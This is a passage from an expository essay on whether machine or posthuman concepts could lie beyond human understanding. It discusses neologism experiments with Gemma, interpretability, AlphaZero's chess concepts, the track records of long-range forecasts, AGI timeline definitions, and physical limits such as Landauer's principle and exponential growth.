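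Another experiment did go in that direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" the new word and answers that were "extremely not" the new word. Gemma gave the first kind an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it responded effusively to the positive request and refused the negative one. The researchers learned something about what Gemma rates highly, but they could already describe it in English.

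In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, its description began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can make up such a description, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the request in place of the new word. They did this for seven simple concepts, including brevity, flattery and refusal. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire produced 83 per cent, and the best single synonym produced 39 per cent.

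Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call "machine-only synonyms", worked although no human would have suggested them. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. But a person can learn in a moment that these models treat "lack" as a request to be brief, and brevity is a concept we already have.

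In a harder case, the researchers trained a new word to make Gemma produce answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the word, but only 28 per cent of the time with a few examples instead. We can define this word, but the definition does not enable us to tell which of two answers Gemini would assign the higher probability. The definition of "gloobish" by the machine's red light had the same defect.

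### Concepts that might resist translation

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it can succeed only if humans can understand the methods that networks learn for *generalising*, or handling cases that were not in their training data. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A counterexample would be a concept that was essential to such a method but that nobody could effectively translate into human concepts.

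They want explanations to match both a network's answers and how it reaches them. For example, one person might work out 25 × 16 by doubling 25 four times, and another by adding 20 × 16 to 5 × 16. Both get 400, but an accurate account of how one person did it would be wrong about the other.

The principle is plausible because a network can generalise only by finding regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of where a pendulum was at each moment. But a short description may not help a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They call the principle a conjecture. A field of research depends on it, but that is not evidence that it is true.

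In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest, by contrast, that a language model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which they call *xeno-representations*. They separate this from other ways a machine might be alien. A machine could be far more capable than us, have goals we dislike or propose ideas that no scientist would have thought of, and we might still understand all of it once somebody explained it.

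Their most useful distinction is between identifying a pattern and interpreting it. Researchers might know where in a network a pattern occurs, measure when it is active, and predict what will happen if they strengthen it, without knowing what it represents. Doctors similarly used ether without knowing how it worked. If people never learned to interpret such a pattern, they could still study it and warn one another when it appeared.

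Pierucci and colleagues argue that xeno-representations are possible because an idealised network has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This version of Hofweber's argument from counting has the further weakness that a real network has only finitely many internal states, because a real computer stores each number with limited precision. We could in principle specify any property of those states by listing the states that have it. At worst, the list would be too long to use in practice.

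Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting cannot show which distinctions trained networks use. They call this an empirical question and sketch a programme for investigating it. They could be clearer about what counts as success, because they sometimes write of concepts that humans are incapable of having and sometimes of concepts that humans do not have. People in 1500 did not have the concept of inflation targeting, but they were capable of having it.

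### Whether different networks agree

If very different learners kept arriving at the same concepts, those concepts would probably reflect the world they were learning about, and posthumans might share some of them with us. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks move towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different tasks or different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

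One way to test this is to give two networks the same 1,000 pictures and, for each picture, list the ten others that each network represents as most similar. If the networks had nothing in common, only about one entry in a hundred would match. We can also compare how the networks arrange all the pictures, including those that are far apart. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić adjusted measures of similarity for the size of the networks and found much weaker evidence that whole arrangements converge, but the networks still represented the same things as close to each other.

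Networks that learned from human pictures and text may agree partly because their data came from us. AlphaZero is again a better test, because it had never seen a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately recovered many human chess concepts from its network. So a learner without human teachers can arrive at some of our concepts. However, AlphaZero played the same game as humans, and any player who loses when their king is trapped has a reason to keep track of the king's safety. This suggests that posthumans might share our concepts for dealing with problems we have in common, but it is little evidence about the concepts they would use for other problems.

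Pierucci and colleagues also point out that two networks could agree on a distinction that people don't have. The word "lack" is a modest example of machines agreeing with each other and not with us, though both models came from the same company. Small changes to a request that seem meaningless to a person can already alter a model's answer drastically, and Hewitt and colleagues expect this gap between people and machines to widen as machines surpass us at more tasks. That is a reasonable guess about what machines will know that we haven't yet been taught, but it leaves open how much we could learn.

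### Failed lessons and bad lessons

The AlphaZero study supports the view that some of a non-human learner's concepts are merely not yet expressible. If Schut and colleagues are right that the concepts were new, people began to learn them within a few lessons, with the brains they already had. Deutsch would have predicted this, but so would someone who thinks human understanding has a limit somewhere beyond these concepts.

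A failure would be much harder to interpret. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero gives less weight to the pawn than to gaining space. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and that the player may have needed more examples. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so a wrong answer did not always mean they had missed the idea.

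The experiments with new words include a clear case of a bad explanation. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma use "like" very often. The word worked perfectly, but the description produced only 32 per cent of the effect. The synonyms Gemma suggested included "solitary" and "isolated", probably because the researchers had started the new word from the numbers for "single". The concept might seem mysterious if we had only these explanations, but a person can explain it in one short sentence.

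Automatic measures of explanation have the same problem. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that turns a network's internal numbers into English and then tries to reconstruct the numbers from the English. A poor reconstruction may only mean that the program is bad at describing, and a good one might depend on words such as "lack" that work for machines in a way no human reader would guess. To find out whether people can understand a description, researchers have to test what people can do with it.

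The incommunicability test would need a teacher that formed its concepts without us and can explain them. No system in these studies qualifies, because AlphaZero cannot talk and language models learned to talk from us. With such a teacher, researchers could teach a concept to people and to machines that started with no more knowledge than the people. They could try many kinds of lesson over several years and let the pupils ask questions and invent notation. If every method taught the machines the concept and the people never improved, we would have some reason to suspect a limit in the human mind, though all the lessons might still have suited machines better.

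## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

A long-range forecast can fail because something the forecaster described did not happen, or because describing what did happen required a concept the forecaster lacked. If present concepts are a very poor guide to the future, the second kind of failure should be common among forecasts now old enough to check.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a well-known list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

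The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, both for hours or days and for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and other work, and cheap missile defence. None of these failures involved a missing concept. Readers in 1967 knew, for example, what it would mean for a person to hibernate.

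Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than half in any other field. He advises forecasters to look for long-running trends in the underlying technology, such as the steady fall in the cost of computing. But people can only extend a trend in something they already know how to measure, so someone in 1967 could have projected the price of a calculation in 2000, but not the number of websites.

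Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, but that statement is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, uses their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to estimate their confidence. They would have bet on these at even money, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they considered all hundred innovations on the first list more likely than that, they gave each a probability above 83 per cent, but fewer than half came true.

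### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. A common reply was that earlier thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. To check this, he asked the research firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

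As Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Its last column, which Karnofsky does not give, shows how the scores fall if every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong.

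| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Among the unambiguous predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

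Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. That year Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, though he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel.

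Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and concludes that people who make a reasonable effort are not hopeless at long-range forecasting. But most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Saying only that something will happen eventually is less risky than naming a year, so these scores are weak evidence of how well anyone can predict when things will happen.

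### Why the scorers disagree

Estimates of the same person's accuracy can differ widely. An admirer of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting as correct some predictions that were a year or two out. A stricter reader checked the list the admirer had cited and found that only 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to rate (7 per cent) had come true as written.

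The method of combining judges' votes also matters. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, and about 12 per cent of their votes were for "true". But the volunteers often disagreed, and only three predictions (about 3 per cent) had an average rating that rounds to "true". Karnofsky counts the votes and includes "weakly true", but still finds that false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

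These scorers mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what deserves credit. A strict standard suits someone who wants to bet on the exact wording of a forecast. A lenient one may be better for someone who wants to know whether the forecaster's general picture was right, but it also makes it easier to count a vague remark as a success.

A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can score highly by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. We could correct for this by comparing the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated people at the time, but such comparisons are rarely available. Their absence is partly why Karnofsky sees a useful record in Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent, while Muehlhauser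 emphasises their overconfidence. Both could be right, because a forecaster who gets 45 per cent of interesting predictions right is worth listening to as long as her listeners disregard her claim to be 90 per cent sure.

Muehlhauser studied old forecasts to learn how far ahead people can predict, and concluded that we can learn little from most of them. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. If "wide access" means access for thousands of people, the forecast came true much earlier than if it means access for billions.

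Some of this vagueness is carelessness, but some may come from missing concepts. Muehlhauser notes that long-range forecasts are often about technologies or measures that nobody has yet defined well. A forecaster in 1964 could not have written that half of all households would have an internet connection by a certain year, because the internet did not exist. She could only have described roughly what such a thing might do. Scorers have good reason to leave out vague forecasts, but doing so may remove many of the cases where forecasters were trying to describe something they had no concept for.

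### Borders and bombs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided vagueness by writing the questions himself. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to give probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, such as whether a particular country would declare that it had nuclear weapons and test one, or whether a particular border would change or part of a country would break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last of these periods ended in 2022.

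They used the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The last column of this table shows the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave that figure every time.

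| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Same figure every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups therefore did better than someone who knew the overall frequency perfectly but had no idea which countries would change. Experts did clearly better than non-experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the period grew longer, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Overall, the results were better than Tetlock had led people to expect. Muehlhauser quotes Tetlock's earlier statement that there was no evidence that political forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits.

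The study is small, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons depends heavily on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. That advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

More importantly, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, describes even its 25-year forecasts as "medium-term". States, borders and nuclear weapons were much the same kinds of thing in 2022 as in 1988. The study is therefore good evidence that people can sometimes predict 25 years ahead when their concepts still apply, but it cannot show how often concepts fail, because it left out cases in which they might.

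In 1997 the participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, a forecast nobody can fully score until 2097. One way to estimate this probability is from the risk in a single year. If that risk is always 1 per cent and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The formula is correct for any event with a constant risk, but using it over a century means assuming that states and weapons of roughly the present kind will still exist.

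### What nobody asked

Every score so far measures the share of predictions that came true. We can also measure the share of important events that were predicted. Suppose 45 of a forecaster's 100 predictions come true, and 55 equally important events happen that she never mentioned. She scores 45 per cent on both measures. If 855 such events happened instead of 55, she would still score 45 per cent on the first measure but only 5 per cent on the second. Her published record would be the same in both cases, because it contains only questions that somebody thought to ask. As Popper argued, nobody could have included the content of a discovery that had not yet been made.

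People living later can partly fill this gap, because they know what happened. In 2009 Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, collected about 1,200 suggestions for the most important innovations of the previous thirty years. Eight judges chose thirty of them. The internet ranked first, followed by personal computers, mobile phones, e-mail and DNA sequencing.

A specialist in 1967 could have described all five inventions. Engineers were already sharing computers over telephone lines, biologists knew that DNA carries instructions in an alphabet of four letters, and in 1965 Ted Nelson had introduced the word "hypertext" for pages that link to one another. Kahn and Wiener did not need new concepts to think of these inventions, although they might have needed to consult specialists. So over thirty or forty years, forecasters seem to miss important inventions more often because they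 do not think of them than because they lack the concepts to describe them. This is only a rough test, since five inventions are a small sample and machines are easier to describe than changes in how people think or live.

Those changes can be hard to foresee even when the machine already exists. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg cites Western Union, the telegraph company that declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. The company knew what a telephone was but misjudged how people would use it.

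Missing concepts probably matter more over longer periods. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had expected long before anyone could build them, including flying machines, submarines, robots, invisibility and telepathy. By contrast, nobody had expected X-rays. The post suggests that Galileo could have imagined a helicopter but would have been baffled by a radar station. He knew about wings and screws, but the theory of electromagnetic waves was more than two centuries away.

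### Theories that nobody had thought of

The history of science provides the closest thing to systematic evidence about unasked questions. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was better than every rival they could think of, while failing to think of other theories that their evidence supported equally well. He calls these *unconceived alternatives*. We know they existed because later scientists thought of them and accepted them. In 1800, for instance, the observed motions of the planets supported Einstein's theory of gravity as well as they supported Newton's, but nobody had thought of Einstein's theory yet.

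One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a child resembles its mother because her body helped produce the particles from which the child grew. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that mother and child might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the theory by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. If the particles travelled in the blood, the rabbits should have had some oddly coloured young, but they had none.

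Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives to their most fundamental theories too. The philosopher Michael Devitt objects that scientists have become much better at finding and testing theories, so the failures of the nineteenth century are a poor guide to the present. There are also far more scientists now, and they have better instruments. Stanford has replied that modern science may be worse at exploring unusual ideas, because depending on grants and colleagues' approval discourages researchers from doing risky work.

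Devitt's objection weakens the inference but doesn't defeat it. Better methods make it less likely that everyone has missed a good alternative, but nobody can count how many remain undiscovered. Stanford's examples also give only a minimum count, because we can't list alternatives that nobody has thought of yet.

The evidence applies only indirectly to forecasting because it concerns fundamental theories, which a forecaster estimating Brazil's population in 2060 may not need. People can also fail to think of a theory even when they have the concepts for it. Darwin could have understood the comparison with the house plans, but nobody in 1800 had the concept of curved space-time on which Einstein's theory depends. Humans later understood all the alternatives Stanford cites, so none of them is evidence for truths beyond human grasp.

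### Questions that lose their meaning

The wording of a forecast can also become ambiguous before the forecast can be checked. Muehlhauser gives some examples of old forecasts that he considers precise enough to judge. One, from 1987, was that 52.0 per cent of women aged 15 to 64 "in Germany" would have registered jobs in 1990. The forecaster probably meant West Germany, but the two German states united in October 1990, so by the end of that year "Germany" also included the East, where far more women had jobs. Another forecast, from 1967, gave the power capacity of the European Economic Community in 2000, by which time the Community had grown from six members to fifteen and changed its name.

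We can still rescue both forecasts by deciding which territory to count. A forecast of how many people will be alive in 2200 would be harder to rescue if minds can by then copy themselves and merge, as Ines did, because we would first have to agree on what counts as a person.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) already have this problem. The term usually means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel.

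Much of this difference comes from the questions, and a person could consistently accept all three dates. The first Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. The Institute's definition is even more demanding, requiring an AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

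The Institute's date is also conditional. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date assuming that they do. A forecaster with exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), so the date by which she considered AGI as likely as not would be later than 2050.

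"AGI" is a fragile concept in the same way as "death", because it combines abilities that usually go together in people. Someone who can do a lawyer's job can usually learn to assemble a model car from instructions. Machines may acquire these abilities decades apart, or may never acquire some of them because nobody needs machines to have them. If so, forecasters could agree about everything machines will be able to do in 2040 and still disagree about whether AGI will have arrived.

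### How question writers protect themselves

Tetlock and colleagues describe a standard for good questions called the *clairvoyance test*. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The forecast about German women fails, because a clairvoyant in 1987 would have had to ask "Which Germany?" But forecasters would have seen no need to specify if they expected the border to stay where it was.

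The most common protection is to replace a vague concept with something measurable. Forecasters can predict a machine's exam score, for example, instead of whether it will be intelligent, which is open to argument. But the measurement may not reflect what people wanted to know. A machine might pass every test on a list and be of little use in an office, or transform the economy without ever building the model car. The measurement can also become unavailable. One of the tests in the first Metaculus question refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that was last held in 2019. Muehlhauser describes a similar problem in checking a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, because one of the two available sources counted people from the age of 15.

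Another method is to name a judge. Muehlhauser cites a Metaculus question on whether certain inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their devices generated energy through a new kind of nuclear reaction. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists, including Martin Rees, would vote. Judges can apply a concept to cases that the question's writer did not foresee. But the forecaster then has to predict what the judges will think as well as what will happen, and over a century, who will replace them.

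If neither method works, the organisers can annul the question so that it affects nobody's score. Metaculus does this when a question's wording turns out not to settle the answer or the question rests on a false assumption. Annulment is fair to the forecasters, but it biases the record further. Suppose someone writes ten questions about the year 2126, and three depend on concepts that no longer apply by then. After the organisers annul those three, a historian who looks only at the scores will find seven questions, all about things that people in 2026 already knew how to describe.

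## What can be forecast without knowing what the beings are like

A question about the distant future is more likely to keep its meaning if it concerns something that holds for every being. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so if two posthumans stay 300 million kilometres apart, each will have to wait more than half an hour for the other to answer a question. This forecast will hold whatever the posthumans want and however we count persons, but we can't use it to predict what they will ask or why.

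Forecasters have several methods for making predictions about future beings without knowing what they are like. In general, the less a method assumes about the beings, the less we can learn about them by using it. Each method also relies on at least one of our present concepts, which might stop applying, as "noon" does at the South Pole.

### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. *The physics of forgetting* explains this with a box that contains a single atom and has a partition down the middle. If the atom is on the left, the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. To erase this *bit*, we have to get the atom into the left half without knowing which half it started in. We can remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A gas of one atom at absolute temperature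 *T* in a volume *V* has a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is a constant of nature, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The atom pushes back against the piston, and adding up the work as the volume shrinks from *V* to *V*/2 gives

work = *kT* ln 2.

The same amount of energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) it is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, and Landauer held that no other way of storing and erasing a bit could use less energy. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so beings who used all of it at 300 kelvins could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. Actual machines will erase fewer, because the minimum applies only if the piston moves infinitely slowly. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) calls that minimum practically unattainable.

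Some critics have called Landauer's principle false, and others trivial. Bennett (2011) replies in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that it is in a sense just a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder never decreases. This may make the principle less interesting to physicists, but it is more useful for forecasting because posthumans could not get around it without breaking one of the best-tested laws in science.

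They could still do more than 10^47 operations a second without breaking any physical law, because the minimum energy requirement applies to erasing information, not to computing. A machine that adds 2 and 5 and keeps only the 7 has erased information, since 3 and 4 would also have given 7. If it keeps the 2 as well, it can work back to the 5, so it has erased nothing. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) reports that Bennett showed in 1973 that any Turing machine has a reversible counterpart that computes the same function. The counterpart records every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its record.

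Present computers are nowhere near this. Loss (2026) writes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that even chips that recover part of their energy move thousands of times *kT* at each node of a circuit. He proposes a design based on electron spins that could use less than *kT* ln 2 per operation. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports circuits that already stay below that figure. A shift register only passes bits along a line, so it doesn't need to erase any.

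Colder machines also use less energy for each erasure, but they need more room. A shell around the Sun that gave off all the Sun's energy as heat at 300 kelvins would have a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Halving the shell's temperature would double the number of erasures possible with the same energy, but the shell would need sixteen times the area, because the heat that each square metre gives off is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Beings might even erase memory by using up something other than energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a scheme that uses up angular momentum, a measure of spin.

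People who accept the same law can disagree about what it implies. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to cool, when the same resources would allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that a civilisation can transfer its disorder to other matter now, at the same rate as later, instead of sending it into the cold background of space, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the reply is right, Sandberg and his colleagues overlooked an option that the law allows. It is easy to make this mistake about beings who may know many more options than we do.

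Landauer's principle applies to physical processes whether or not anyone calls them computing. If a process takes two different starting states to the same end state, the difference between them must be preserved in something else. The principle's implications for posthuman lives are more doubtful. It limits thought only if thinking requires erasing information, and nobody knows how many erasures a posthuman's thought would need.

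### The arithmetic of growth

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, asks what would happen if the world economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. On a high estimate, the Milky Way has the mass of 4.5 × 10^12 Suns. If it were all hydrogen, the lightest element, it would contain about 5 × 10^69 atoms. The economy would then have to produce about six times the world's present output for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody could bring in atoms from outside the galaxy, because even at the speed of light a traveller would cover only 8,200 light-years in that time and could not reach most of the galaxy itself.

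The exact figures hardly matter. If the estimate of the number of atoms were a thousand times too low, growth at 2 per cent a year would make up the difference in about 350 years. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20.

One reader of *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the connection between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure". The worry is reasonable, because people pay for songs and theorems, which use hardly any matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers by supposing that one second of bliss could be worth as much as the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each with a year of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would reach this total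 in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds about 116 years.) For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better still.

He does not claim to have proved this impossible. Perhaps someone will redesign experience so completely that a few atoms can support astronomical amounts of value. But he sees no reason why beings who could do that would approach the limit at a steady 2 per cent a year.

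The argument rules out only a future in which growth continues at about its present rate for ten thousand years. Growth could still slow to nothing, speed up until it reached the limits, or end in a catastrophe. We can't infer from the arithmetic which will happen or when, or even whether the economy of 2200 will be bigger than today's. But many people take such growth for granted, so it is useful to know that it must end at some point.

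Statisticians use prices to add up unlike things, such as bread and haircuts, when they calculate whether an economy has doubled. This method can go wrong even while everyone is still trading. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the remark that full automation could bring explosive growth "in every intuitive sense" while growth in real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, fell.

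Measured growth could stay low even if machines' output grew quickly, because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machines double their output every year, but their products become so cheap that people spend only 1 per cent of their money on them. They spend the rest on the company of other humans, which does not increase. Measured growth would then be 1 per cent a year. Growth could not be measured this way among posthumans who never bought anything.

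Karnofsky also cites a version of the argument that avoids prices. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it increases about tenfold each century. It would equal the output of the Sun within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500. Energy is a more robust concept than price, but this version is narrower, because life could keep improving after energy use stopped growing.

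### Exploratory engineering

Physical laws limit what any being could do. The engineer Eric Drexler instead looks for things that a well-equipped civilisation could certainly do. In *Engines of Creation*, he agrees with Popper that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, but he points out that engineers can design things without new science, and even without exact figures. A suspension bridge will stand if the stress in its cables stays below the stress that would break them, whatever those two numbers are. So people can sometimes show that a machine would work long before anyone can build it.

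Drexler calls this *exploratory engineering*. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) contrast it with ordinary engineering in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*. The exploratory engineer uses cautious estimates of how well future materials will perform, avoids poorly understood effects, and chooses simple designs with large safety margins. The product need not be one that anyone can make today, or that anyone would want to make later, since better ones may exist by then.

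Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is a good example. In 1903, forty-one years before a rocket first reached space, he argued that liquid fuel could carry one away from the Earth. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *u*, and burning its fuel reduces its mass from *m*₀ to *m*₁, then

gain in speed = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

The calculation of how heavy a rocket must be to escape from the Earth is the same for posthumans as for us. The rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the ratio of the rocket's starting mass to its final mass, *m*₀/*m*₁, must be e^(11.2/4.4), or about 13. Ignoring air resistance and gravity during the burn, a 13-tonne rocket can send one tonne away for good. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre a second, the rocket would have to weigh about 73,000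 tonnes to do the same.

Epoch AI admits that it chose this example because it succeeded, but Drexler discusses failures as well. Leonardo da Vinci drew ball bearings about three hundred years before engineers used them, and better-shaped gear teeth almost two hundred years before anyone made them, but his flying machines could never have worked. He understood levers and geometry, whereas nobody in his time had a science of air flow. Even with gears he missed possibilities such as the mechanical computer, which Drexler notes he could have foreseen if the method left no gaps. A floor set this way will therefore usually be too low.

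Drexler's main proposal was the *assembler*, a molecular machine that would build things a few atoms at a time. In his 1986 book, he expected such machines to transform the world within ten to fifty years, but he also warned that engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive. Forty years later, nobody has built one. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, by a critic, finds no obvious conflict with physical law but identifies other difficulties. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson accepts most of the engineering but objects to the timing. He points out that the designs are consistent with technology advancing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

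The method can tell us something about a superintelligence even if we cannot follow its reasoning. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. If someone could show that these systems could build an assembler within a few years, a billion much more intelligent systems could do so too. A beginner who has found a checkmate likewise knows that a grandmaster could win from the same position, perhaps with different moves. We learn less if the expert-level systems would fail, because more intelligent systems might find a way that they missed.

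All these claims are about what someone *could* build, and they assume a builder who can make a plan and carry it out. A trillion posthumans might each know how to make a rocket but never manage to act together. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry. The floor therefore supports a forecast only if we also have reason to expect beings to use their abilities.

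### Selection and competition

In an essay for The Conversation, Sandberg predicts that, in the year one million, trillions of artificial minds will run on the Sun's energy, alongside "strange things we do not have words for yet". He expects most minds to be software because the same matter and sunlight would support many more software minds than humans. He also thinks these minds could change much faster than animals do. He says human-level AI will probably happen if it can.

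Selection is one reason to think we can forecast some things about future beings without knowing what they are like. If one kind of being makes more lasting copies of itself than another, it will eventually outnumber the other, whatever either is like. Suppose one posthuman in a million belongs to a kind whose numbers grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. Without knowing anything about that kind's thoughts, we can calculate that it will make up half the population after about 1,400 years.

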